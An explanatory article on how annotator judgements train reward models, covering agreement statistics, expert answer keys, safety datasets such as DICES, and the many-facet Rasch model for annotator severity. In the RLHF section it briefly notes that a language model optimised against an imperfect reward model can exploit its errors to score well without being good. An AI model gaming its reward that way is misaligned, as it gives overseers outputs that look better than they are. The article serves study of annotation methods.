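# Training annotators from worked examples, and how annotator severity affects reward-model data

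## How human judgements train a reward model

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single number that estimates how highly people would rate the response. Developers train it on judgements from annotators, the crowdworkers and contractors they pay to compare, score or flag texts. The reward model then takes the annotators' place while a language model trains, because training requires a judgement of every new response and no team of people could keep up. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

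Annotators' habits pass into the reward model along with their judgement, so developers have to consider both accuracy and severity. Accuracy is how often annotators match an expert key, a set of labels fixed by experts for the same items. Many projects try to raise it by showing annotators worked examples, which are items with the correct label and often a written rationale. Severity is an annotator's persistent tendency to give the less favourable verdict.

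### From the annotator's screen to the language model

The best-documented case is InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes its training in three stages. Annotators first wrote example answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned its language model GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. Annotators then ranked the model's outputs on about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained the reward model on those rankings. The last stage used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels.

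In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives the example of a prompt asking for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Response A credits Rayleigh scattering, in which air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Response B attributes the colour to the way light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff". On the InstructGPT screen, an annotator would see each response on its own, give it an overall score from 1 to 7 and answer yes/no questions about its content. She would then rank the responses on a second page. If she ranked A first, the reward model's training data would gain one record containing the prompt, the chosen response A and the rejected response B.

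Ouyang and colleagues showed annotators four to nine responses per prompt, so one ranking produced 6 to 36 pairs. The interface encouraged annotators to tie responses of similar quality, but the researchers dropped the tied pairs before training.

To build the reward model, they took a language model, removed the final layer that predicts the next word and put in its place a layer that yields one number. After training on the pairs, this network should give A a higher score than B. It should also give sensible scores to answers about the sky that no annotator has read, and the third stage depends on that. There the language model receives a prompt and writes a fresh response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A penalty, which grows as the language model drifts from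 its fine-tuned starting point, comes off the score:

reward = r(prompt, response) − β · log(probability under the current model / probability under the starting model)

Ouyang and colleagues set the penalty's weight, β, at 0.02. Without such a penalty, the language model can learn to produce responses that score well but are not good, because the reward model is only an approximation and optimisation will exploit its errors.

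The annotators preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 85% of the time. They also preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. But the paper acknowledges that the model follows the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the annotators and the researchers who instructed them.

### What a label looks like

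The simplest label is a yes/no flag. InstructGPT's annotators marked whether a response contained violent content, denigrated a protected class or gave harmful advice, among other things. Ouyang and colleagues had first asked whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped this broader question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. Flags can be used to compute rewards as well as to evaluate a model. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) separates preference feedback from rule-violation feedback, in which annotators assess how far a response breaks a set of rules, and notes that the rule-based rewards for OpenAI's GPT-4 came from classifiers built on GPT-4 itself.

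An absolute score rates one response on its own, commonly on a scale of 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. Lambert reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers usually keep such scores as metadata and train on comparisons. Developers can also turn scores into comparisons. For example, UltraFeedback, a public dataset, pairs the highest-scoring response to each prompt with a randomly picked lower-scoring one.

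In a pairwise choice, the annotator picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Much of the format's appeal is that people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not have written either. The choice only ranks the responses against each other, so if both are wrong, the chosen one is just less wrong, and the record does not show this.

On some interfaces, annotators also rate how much better the preferred response is. A five-point scale might run from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". An eight-point scale, which Anthropic used in its early work on the Claude models, has no midpoint, so annotators must favour one response. Developers commonly reduce these ratings to chosen and rejected, so most of the detail never reaches the reward model. For Llama 2, Meta tried to keep it by adding a margin to the training loss, which required a wider gap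 in score when one response was strongly preferred. Lambert notes that Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains from it at scale.

### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all reward models use one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each item a positive strength p. The chance that a judge prefers A to B is then A's share of the two strengths:

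P(A preferred to B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

A neural network naturally produces numbers that may be negative, so reward modelling writes each strength as e raised to a score r. Dividing top and bottom by e^r(A) gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ, the sigmoid function, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1.5 points gives about 82%.

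Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Taking the logarithm and flipping the sign turns that aim into a quantity to minimise, the loss for a single pair:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss measures how badly the reward model's scores predicted the annotator's choice. If the explanation with Rayleigh scattering scores 1.5 points higher than the vague answer and the annotator chose it, the loss is about 0.20 and training changes the scores little. If she had chosen the vague answer, the loss would be 1.70 and training would push the two scores strongly towards each other. When the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69 whichever response she chooses.

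The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point themselves, which they did by shifting the scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged 0. The formula also has no term for the annotator, so it treats all annotators' choices as draws from a single set of scores and any disagreement between annotators as chance.

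Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, ask why the Bradley-Terry model, which was made for repeated contests, works for reward modelling. In a public arena where users vote between chatbots, 130 chatbots had been compared more than 1.7 million times, over 26,000 times each on average, which is ample for estimating 130 scores. In reward modelling, a response is typically compared only once, with one other response, so there are about half as many comparisons as responses, far too few to estimate each score separately. The reward model can still estimate scores because it predicts them from features of the text, and so uses information from similar responses. One annotator's verdict on one pair therefore also changes the scores of texts that the annotator never saw. Sun and colleagues also argue that the Bradley-Terry form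 is unnecessary, since picking the best response requires only the right order, which an ordinary classifier can also supply.

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) swapped the chosen and rejected responses in randomly chosen pairs from four public datasets, then trained reward models on the result. They report that accuracy held up until 30 to 40% of the labels were wrong. With 30% flipped, most models kept 90% or more of their peak accuracy, but one 7-billion-parameter model kept only 79% on Anthropic's dataset. The predicted probabilities also moved closer to one half, so the models still ordered most pairs correctly but with much less confidence. Because the flips were random, the result is little evidence that reward models can tolerate errors that all lean the same way.

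### Who the annotators are

Crowdworkers do short tasks on an open platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and are usually paid per task. Contractors work for longer stretches, through a freelance site or an agency. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked outputs that the researchers had already labelled. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own labels on each task, then used their judgement to make the final choice. Of the 19 annotators who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35.

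The screened annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group from the same vendors, hired without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening did not raise agreement. Ouyang and colleagues also split the annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the groups they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of the left-out group with 69.6%, so most of what they learned carried over to other annotators.

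Professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular language models, according to Lambert. Developers buy it in batches from specialist vendors and write long instructions that cover unusual cases. A small contract costs around $500,000 and might run for six weeks, and the buyer can expect to discard much of the early work. Developers use subject experts when general knowledge isn't enough. Models now write most example answers, but Lambert says in his lecture that developers still need people to write them in areas such as healthcare and law.

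Language models also make many of the judgements. In some datasets they produce both the responses and the preferences, and in mathematics a program can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one without an annotator. Lambert's *Lecture 8* adds that code can also check whether a response follows some instructions, such as a request for an answer in lower case. Many teams new to RLHF skip human data because of its cost. The leading companies use both human and model-generated data, in proportions that they do not publish. According to Lambert's textbook, as of 2026 no developer of an open model is known to have released all of the model's human preference data together with the methods used to collect it; the largest recent releases are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets. Evidence about annotators therefore comes mainly from public datasets and older projects such as InstructGPT, and it is hard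 to tell how well it describes current practice inside the large laboratories.

### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. It is easy to misread because two people who label at random will also agree some of the time, and most of the time when the category is rare.

Suppose two annotators each flag 10 responses out of 100 as harmful, and agree on 90. The counts must then be these:

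| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A does not flag | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

If each had scattered ten flags at random, both would flag an item 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both would pass it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Chance agreement is therefore 82%. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

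kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The low value fits the table, where both annotators flagged only five of the 15 responses that at least one of them flagged. If each had flagged half of the items, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. For pairwise choices, chance agreement is about 50% if annotators favour neither screen position and ties are excluded. The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's annotators would then correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.45, about the same as for the 90% agreement on harm flags.

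Kappa in this form handles two annotators who label the same items. Preference and safety datasets often have dozens, each of whom sees a fraction of the material, and for these researchers tend to use Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha can be calculated for any number of annotators, even when some labels are missing. On a rating scale, it can treat a disagreement between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5. Its estimate of chance agreement comes from all the labels pooled, whereas kappa uses each annotator's own rates. In the example above, alpha is about 0.45, nearly the same as kappa. Social scientists commonly ask for an alpha of at least 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. Much preference data would not meet this standard.

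Because kappa and alpha treat chance agreement differently, kappa can rise when one annotator flags more readily than the other. If two annotators each flag 20 items out of 100 and agree on 80, kappa is 0.38. If one instead flags 10 items and the other flags the same 10 plus 20 more, they still agree on 80, but every disagreement runs in one direction and kappa rises to 0.41. Alpha is 0.38 in both cases. Neither coefficient reveals that the second pair differ in severity.

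## What an expert key is and what agreement with it shows

Kappa and alpha compare annotators only with one another. Accuracy compares an annotator with an expert key, so her score depends on the key's quality as well as her own skill.

### How experts make a key

The cheapest way to make an expert key is to have one expert label every item. The key then includes her mistakes and habits, and there is no second set of labels to reveal them.

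One expert can write a key and other experts can check it against a written policy. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes such a key for 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. An in-house trust-and-safety expert labelled each conversation safe or unsafe and gave a reason, and a pool of five experts then verified the label. These experts also write the guidelines for annotators and oversee safety evaluations, so the key is close to a panel's application of company policy. But reviewers who see a proposed label first may accept it even when they would have chosen a different one themselves, so their approval is weaker evidence than five independent labels would be.

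In adjudication, two or more people label each item independently and then settle their differences. Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing CAD*, did this for 26,550 Reddit titles, posts and comments. Their six categories included abuse of a person, abuse of a social group and "counter speech", which means replies that challenge someone else's abuse. Twelve analysts trained for four weeks. Two of them independently labelled each entry after reading the thread up to that point, and highlighted the words that justified the label. The analysts then discussed every disagreement using the codebook, led by a postdoctoral researcher with long experience of online abuse. At the end, this expert reviewed all the labels in one go, because both the codebook and the analysts' understanding of it had changed during the work.

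Some of the settled labels look odd at first. "Orange man bad" mocks Donald Trump's opponents, and the group labelled it accordingly, although the phrase seems to attack Trump himself.

Before discussion, the analysts' average kappa was 0.583, ranging from 0.267 for counter speech to 0.754 for non-hateful uses of slurs. Adjudication replaced the disagreements with single labels, but it doesn't show how often a different group under a different expert would have chosen the same labels. Discussion also covers only the items on which people disagree, so if both analysts missed an abusive comment, only the final review could have caught it.

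The choice of test items also affects what a score shows. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), a study of how annotators' identity affects their labels, used a 50-question screening test. Candidates saw an explanation whenever they got an item wrong, and needed 75% accuracy to continue. The researchers left out ambiguous items about the identity groups under study, to avoid asserting a correct answer for them. This was sensible, but a candidate who scores 75% on such a test will probably do worse on real material, which includes the ambiguous cases.

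### Agreement, accuracy and validity

Neither agreement among annotators nor accuracy against a key shows whether the key is valid, that is, whether it records what the project set out to measure. Researchers often report agreement, accuracy or validity as if it established the other two.

Suppose every annotator in a yes/no task is right on a share a of the items and all errors are independent. Two annotators then match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens a² + (1 − a)² of the time. The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's annotators would fit an accuracy of about 84%. It would also fit an accuracy of 16%, because two people who are usually wrong tend to give the same wrong answer. Only outside evidence, such as an expert key, can rule out the lower figure.

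The DICES conversations show how much agreement and accuracy can differ. Besides the experts, 104 crowdworkers in the United States labelled all 350 conversations, and *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) compares their majority verdict on each with the key. With so many votes, a second pool of the same make-up would probably produce much the same majorities, but the majority matched the key on only 66% of conversations. On 30% the experts chose "unsafe" and the majority "safe", and on 4% the reverse. The experts had labelled half of the conversations unsafe, so chance agreement was 50% and the kappa between majority and key works out at about 0.32. Wang and colleagues report an equivalent figure of 0.20 for individual labels.

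Validity is harder to check because comparing labels cannot establish it. In one of the conversations, a user wishes the chatbot a happy Fourth of July and offers to spell its name in fireworks, and the chatbot picks a Catherine wheel. The experts labelled this unsafe because fireworks are regulated goods. The label may accurately record company policy, but it is a doubtful record of what could hurt somebody, and fireworks laws differ between American states. An annotator who labels the conversation safe gets a lower accuracy score whether the project meant to measure compliance with policy or potential harm.

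Crowdworkers and experts agreed least about company policy. Their kappa was 0.13 for policy-specific guidelines, compared with 0.31 for harmful content and 0.40 for political affiliation. Both groups cited the policy guidelines at similar rates but for different conversations, which suggests that the crowdworkers did not know what the company meant by them.

### The ceiling that an imperfect key sets

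Even a key that measures the right thing will contain some wrong labels. Let a be the share of items on which the annotator is right, and b the share on which the key is right. With yes/no labels and independent errors, the annotator's expected score is

expected agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

An annotator who is right 95% of the time, scored against a key that is right 90% of the time, gets 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86. The first term covers the items both get right, and the second covers those both get wrong. Her apparent error rate is 14%, nearly three times her real rate of 5%. A perfect annotator would score 90%, the maximum. The key's errors also shrink the differences between annotators, since each ten points of real accuracy adds only eight points to the score.

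The assumption of independent errors is often false, because an item that misleads an expert is likely to mislead an annotator too. The table shows annotators' scores against a key that is right on 90 of 100 items, first with independent errors and then with errors that overlap the key's as much as possible.

| Annotator's real accuracy | Score, independent errors | Score, shared errors |
|---|---|---|
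| 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 95% | 86% | 95% |
| 90% | 82% | 100% |
| 85% | 78% | 95% |

With shared errors, the perfect annotator gets the lowest score of the four, and the annotator who repeats all the key's mistakes gets full marks. If the training examples and rationales come from the same experts as the key, annotators learn the experts' mistakes along with their knowledge, and both raise the score. Higher agreement with the key after training is therefore ambiguous unless someone has checked the key independently.

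Wrong labels can account for a good part of a classifier's apparent errors. Vidgen and colleagues cite an earlier study of online prejudice against East Asians in which annotation mistakes caused 27% of the apparent errors.

### Whether labels closer to the key are better labels

Most projects assume that they are. The argument behind the assumption has several steps:

1. Each item has a label that is right for the project's purpose.
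2. Experts find that label more often than annotators do.
3. The key faithfully records what the experts found.
4. So when an annotator and the key differ, the annotator is probably the one in error.
5. A reward model learns better from labels with fewer errors.
6. So labels closer to the key are better labels to train on.

How often a disagreement with the key is the annotator's mistake depends on how much more accurate the experts are. Suppose the key is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent of the annotator's. An annotator who is right 80% of the time will differ from the key on 26% of items and be wrong in about 69% of those cases. An annotator who is right 95% of the time will be wrong in only 32% of disagreements, so changing her labels to match the key would make them less accurate.

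Experts disagree among themselves, which casts doubt on whether there is a single right label. After a month of training on one codebook, Vidgen and colleagues' analysts still reached only moderate agreement. But people also disagree about questions that have a definite answer, so moderate agreement alone is weak evidence against a single right label. Disagreement that remains after discussion is stronger evidence. In this project the analysts settled every case, which suggests that some of their differences came from oversights or unclear guidelines. But the procedure required a single label, so some analysts may simply have given in.

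Experts also hold particular values. Goyal and colleagues cite work in which a classifier trained on expert-labelled tweets flagged "Black-aligned" tweets as sexist at nearly twice the rate of "White-aligned" ones. Wang and colleagues had no information about the DICES experts' backgrounds, so they could not examine how those backgrounds affected the key.

A further objection is that harm depends on who is affected, and they may notice things that experts miss. Wang and colleagues mention a study in which community members recognised gang-related items in Twitter images that social-work graduate students trained in the subject had overlooked.

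Goyal and colleagues tested the idea on 25,500 news comments. Five annotators from each of three separate American pools labelled every comment. The first pool was African American, the second was LGBTQ, and the third was neither. The odds that the third pool would call a comment a threat were 0.71 times those of the African American pool and 0.82 times those of the LGBTQ pool. Most other differences were small, and they varied in direction. For example, the third pool was slightly more likely than the African American pool to call a comment an insult.

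Annotators' identity had a measurable but usually small effect on the labels. On about 12% of comments, the average toxicity score from the African American or LGBTQ pool differed from the third pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. Of those comments, 71% mentioned an identity group, only slightly more than the two thirds of all comments that the researchers had selected because they mentioned one. With five annotators per pool, some of these differences must be due to chance.

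The DICES results also give the objection only limited support. Kappa with the key was 0.16 for White annotators and between 0.20 and 0.22 for the other ethnic groups, and the differences may not be robust. Agreement with the key was low in every group, so ethnicity explains little of the gap between annotators and experts. The experts also cited bias over inherited attributes more often than the crowdworkers did (24.6% of cases versus 11.6%), which is the opposite of what one would expect if experts overlooked such harms.

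Ethnicity seems to matter more on particular conversations. In one, a user proposes to look for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully agrees to wait. Among Black annotators, 71% called this unsafe, compared with 70% of Latine, 59% of Asian and 44% of White annotators. Each group had only 21 to 25 members, and Wang and colleagues picked the conversation as an illustration, so the exact gaps deserve little weight. The key matched the Black and Latine majorities. A majority vote in an all-White pool would not have flagged the conversation, so replacing experts with a vote does not remove the problem.

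None of these figures shows how an annotator's background affects a judgement. For *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowdworkers to rate the fairness of a job advertisement and a beauty advertisement, highlight the passages that mattered, and explain how their own identity had shaped their reading. The researchers then interviewed five of the crowdworkers. One Black woman drew on her gender when she criticised the job advertisement and on her ethnicity when she criticised the beauty advertisement, so a fixed demographic label would have missed part of her reasoning. Another annotator rated the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that its requirement for native English speakers could exclude fluent bilinguals.

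In the second case, having to give reasons led the annotator to reconsider, which suggests that a label may not record a settled view. Arzberger and colleagues criticise deferring to an expert adjudicator because it erases who held which view and why. Their evidence is qualitative. They chose texts with obvious cues about fairness and asked directly about identity, so the study does not show how much social position affects labels in ordinary work.

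### Applying a rule and recording a range of views

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, reply that the dispute conflates two kinds of annotation. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply one belief set out in the guidelines, whether or not they share it. A social media company needs these labels if it wants a model to enforce its content policy. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own opinions, and the dataset works like a survey.

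The argument for the key largely holds for prescriptive work, because the right label is whatever the rule implies, and the people who wrote the rule are well placed to supply it. When annotators disagree, either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap. The objection about experts' values still stands, but it applies to the rule, which outsiders can read and dispute if the developer publishes it.

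Descriptive work has no key, so annotators can't be scored for accuracy, and agreement between them at best measures how contentious the material is. The difficulty is sampling, because a fair picture of opinion on each item may require dozens or hundreds of annotators from the population of interest.

To illustrate the contrast, Röttger and colleagues gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 British crowdworkers, each with different instructions:

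| Instructions | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The researchers chose posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one, so agreement on ordinary posts would probably be higher in every group. That makes the result with detailed guidelines more striking. The short definition did no better than asking for personal opinions, which suggests that telling annotators to be objective achieves little unless they also learn how to decide. These figures measure agreement, not accuracy, so they don't show whether the 20 people with guidelines applied them as the researchers intended.

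Röttger and colleagues class Vidgen and colleagues' Reddit dataset as strongly prescriptive. They consider neither the prescriptive nor the descriptive approach inherently better, but warn against data that falls between the two, because its labels neither reflect one belief consistently nor capture an interpretable range of views. Safety data can easily have this problem. Wang and colleagues point out that judging a chatbot's safety involves both company policy and social experience, and that some policies rest on sensitive information that crowdworkers cannot access.

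### A borderline conversation

In another DICES conversation, a user asks why Asian people are "so scrawny". The chatbot replies that it may not be the best one to ask, and asks why the user wants to know. The experts labelled this unsafe for bias over an inherited attribute, while 70 of the 104 crowdworkers labelled it safe. The annotators were assessing only the chatbot's last reply.

On a prescriptive reading, the answer depends on the policy. If the policy requires the chatbot to challenge a demeaning premise, the reply fails and the 70 crowdworkers made a mistake, which a worked example with a rationale might have prevented. If it only requires the chatbot to avoid stating stereotypes itself, the reply passes and the key is wrong. Aroyo and colleagues summarise the question about unfair bias as whether the conversation incites hatred against a person or group. Taken literally, that wording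 supports the crowdworkers' answer. The experts may have had a broader rule in mind, but an annotator could not have inferred it from the question.

On a descriptive reading, the result is the roughly two-thirds to one-third split, and nobody made a mistake. The answers of the 21 Asian annotators are worth reporting separately because the user's question is about Asian people, but 21 is too few for a precise estimate.

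A reward model still has to give the chatbot's reply a single score. The developer can train it on the experts' label, the majority's label, or the proportion of annotators who chose each label, and the score will depend on that decision.

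## What severity is and how it differs from other annotator effects

The 34 crowdworkers who labelled that reply unsafe may have objected to what the chatbot left unsaid, or they may flag more replies than other people do. We cannot tell which from a single conversation, because severity is an annotator's tendency to judge consistently more harshly or more leniently than others, whatever she is judging, and it can only be seen over many items.

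An annotator's severity is the amount by which her verdicts are less favourable than those of the average annotator on the same items. A severe annotator gives lower scores on a quality scale and flags items as harmful more readily. A lenient annotator does the opposite. The comparison has to cover the same items because an annotator's low scores may only mean that she received poor ones. Severity also depends on the comparison group, so an annotator who seems severe compared with crowdworkers may seem lenient compared with the experts who wrote the answer key.

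### Other ways to differ

Suppose five annotators score the same five responses from 1 to 7. The first is typical of the group, and each of the others differs from her in one way.

| Annotator | A | B | C | D | E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4.0 |
| Severe | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Central | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.0 |
| Inconsistent | 4 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 4.0 |
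| Objects to C | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 3.4 |

The severe annotator scores every response one point lower than the typical annotator does, so her scores keep the same order and the same gaps between responses. Adding one point to each of her scores would make them match the typical annotator's, but adding a constant to the scores in any of the other rows would not.

Centrality is a preference for the middle of the scale. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) gives the example of someone who uses only 3, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale. This brings the scores of good and bad responses closer together and can hide a real difference between two systems. Some annotators have the opposite habit, extremity, and favour the ends of the scale.

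An inconsistent annotator does not apply a steady standard. She may be tired, careless or unsure of the instructions. Some of her scores are too high and others too low, so her average in the table is normal even though her ranking is mostly wrong.

The last annotator agrees with the typical one about four responses but strongly dislikes C, perhaps because it jokes about religion. The two annotators differ in their values about particular content, but someone who saw only the averages would think the last one was mildly severe.

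Annotators' values can also make them harsher on some texts and more lenient on others, which a single level of severity cannot explain. In two online studies, according to their abstract on Paper Digest, annotators who scored highly on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely than others to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic.

Halo occurs when an annotator's overall impression of an item influences every answer about it, as when an annotator who enjoys a response's style also gives it a higher score for factual accuracy. It shows only when annotators answer several questions about each item, and it is hard to prove because good qualities often do occur together.

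### The many-facet Rasch model

To separate severity from the quality of the items, researchers use the many-facet Rasch model. John Linacre published it in 1989 as an extension of the model that Georg Rasch had devised for intelligence and attainment tests. It describes the choice between two neighbouring categories on a scale, such as "good" (category k) and "fair" (category k − 1):

log( P(k) / P(k − 1) ) = item quality − question difficulty − annotator severity − category threshold

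The left side is a log-odds, measured in logits. At zero, the two categories are equally likely, and each additional logit multiplies the odds of the higher category by about 2.7.

Better items have higher odds of receiving the higher category. Question difficulty lowers the odds for every annotator. For example, it may be harder for a response to score well on factual accuracy than on coherence. An annotator's severity lowers the odds by the same amount on every item and question that annotator rates. The category threshold lets the steps between categories differ in size, since moving from "good" to "excellent" may take a larger improvement than moving from "poor" to "fair". All four terms are in logits, so one can directly compare the gap in severity between two annotators with the gap in quality between two items.

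A harm flag has only two categories. Let "safe" be the higher one, because it is the more favourable verdict, and set the single threshold at zero. Then

P(safe) = σ(item quality − question difficulty − annotator severity)

where σ is the same sigmoid function as in the Bradley-Terry model. An item is at the midpoint when its quality equals the question's difficulty, so that the average annotator flags it half of the time. An annotator who is one logit more severe than average labels it safe with probability σ(−1), or 27%, and therefore flags it 73% of the time. An annotator who is one logit more lenient than average flags it 27% of the time. The effect is much smaller on clear cases:

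| Item | One logit lenient | Average | One logit severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless (3 logits above the midpoint) | 2% | 5% | 12% |
| At the midpoint | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| Clearly harmful (3 logits below the midpoint) | 88% | 95% | 98% |

On longer scales, the thresholds can also capture centrality if each annotator has her own set. Suppose the scale is "poor", "fair" and "good", and a response is one logit above the midpoint. An annotator with thresholds at −0.5 and 0.5 calls it "good" 57% of the time and "fair" 35%. If her thresholds are at −2 and 2, "fair" covers a much wider range of quality, and she calls the response "good" 26% of the time and "fair" 71%. Wide spacing therefore indicates centrality. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, who apply the model to ratings of summaries that OpenAI collected, measure centrality by the standard deviation of an annotator's thresholds, although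 another sentence in their paper links it to narrow spacing.

Readers need to check the sign of severity in each paper. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) fits the model to judgements of hate speech by people and language models. It numbers the answers so that a higher category means a more hateful comment, but keeps the minus sign in front of severity. A "severe" rater in this paper is therefore less likely to call a comment hateful, which makes that rater lenient under the definition above. A rater with a severity of +1 on the paper's scale would flag a midpoint comment 27% of the time, compared with 73% under the definition above. Other papers on the same data use the same convention as *Rating the Raters*.

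The standard model also treats all annotators as equally consistent. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin consider this unrealistic in many settings (*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, 2026). They multiply the whole difference between item and standard by the annotator's discrimination, which is how strongly her verdicts respond to quality. An annotator of average severity with half the usual discrimination flags the clearly harmful item 82% of the time instead of 95%, and the clearly harmless one 18% of the time instead of 5%.

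The model also lets an annotator's severity vary between items and depend on the quality of the item she has just judged. Her discrimination can change during a session through practice or fatigue. Estimating each of these effects well takes more ratings per annotator than many annotation projects collect.

### Linkage

The model can separate severity from item quality only if annotators score some of the same responses. Suppose Ana scores ten responses and averages 5, while Ben scores ten different responses and averages 4. Ben may be more severe, his responses may be worse, or both. Adding one logit to Ben's severity and one logit to the quality of each of his responses leaves every prediction unchanged, so more scores from Ana and Ben on separate sets of responses can't distinguish between these explanations.

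If Ana and Ben score the same responses, any lasting gap between their scores comes from the annotators, because both are judging work of the same quality. If they share no responses, but Cara scores some of Ana's and some of Ben's, we can still compare Ana and Ben indirectly by comparing each of them with Cara. This chain of shared responses is called linkage.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five annotators per item, but add that repeated ratings are not enough. If one team scores the first half of a dataset and another scores the second half, the two teams can't be compared, even if every item has five ratings.

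Random assignment can partly make up for annotators not scoring the same responses. When a program assigns responses at random, two annotators' sets have the same quality on average, so a persistent gap in scores probably reflects severity. With only 20 responses each, however, an annotator who happens to get weaker responses can easily look severe.

### What fit statistics show

After estimating all the terms, researchers can compare each of an annotator's answers with the one that the model predicts. A common summary is the infit mean-square:

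infit = sum of (actual answer − expected answer)² / sum of the variances that the model predicts

The expected value is 1. Severity alone does not raise it, because the predictions already allow for severity, so a reliably harsh annotator fits well. Values above 1 mean an annotator's answers are noisier than expected, and researchers commonly treat values of 2 or more as damaging. Values well below 1 mean her answers vary too little, perhaps because she favours certain options.

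Infit depends on the items as well as the annotator. An annotator who flips a coin would score about 1 on midpoint items, where the model gives each answer a probability of one half, and about 10 on items three logits from the midpoint. A project therefore needs clear items to detect careless work, although borderline items give more information about severity.

Annotators can have a high infit for different reasons. One who objects only to jokes about religion will also give answers that differ from the model's predictions, so a project that removes everyone with a high infit may remove some people for their views. Looking at the unexpected answers helps to show whether an annotator's views explain them. Amidei, Piwek and Willis, in *Identifying Annotator Bias*, propose a related use of item response theory, the family of models that includes Rasch's, to spot outlying annotators and improve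 the guidelines.

### The Measuring Hate Speech corpus

The main application of the many-facet Rasch model to harmful content is a public dataset of social media comments. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) describes the dataset, for which 11,143 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers answered ten questions about 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Nine questions cover sentiment, respect, insult, humiliation, inferior or superior status, dehumanisation, violence, genocide, and whether the comment attacks or defends a group. The tenth asks directly whether the comment is hate speech.

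Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues built the dataset to place comments on a continuous scale from supportive speech to calls for genocide (*Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, 2020). A longer version of the paper, *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* (2020), reports that hate speech makes up 1% or less of online communication. The researchers therefore sampled more heavily from comments that a preliminary model predicted to be hateful or supportive.

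On the resulting scale, a comment that calls people "human cockroaches" scores 1.51 logits, and one that demands the deportation or killing of an ethnic group scores 2.69. A one-logit difference in severity between two annotators is nearly as large as the difference between these two scores.

The researchers planned in advance how to link the annotators through shared comments. Each annotator received 26 comments. Twenty came in groups of four, and the researchers randomly assigned each group to four annotators' batches. The other six came from a reference set that the researchers had picked as clear examples of the different levels. The shared comments connected all the annotators in one network and gave each of them material from across the scale.

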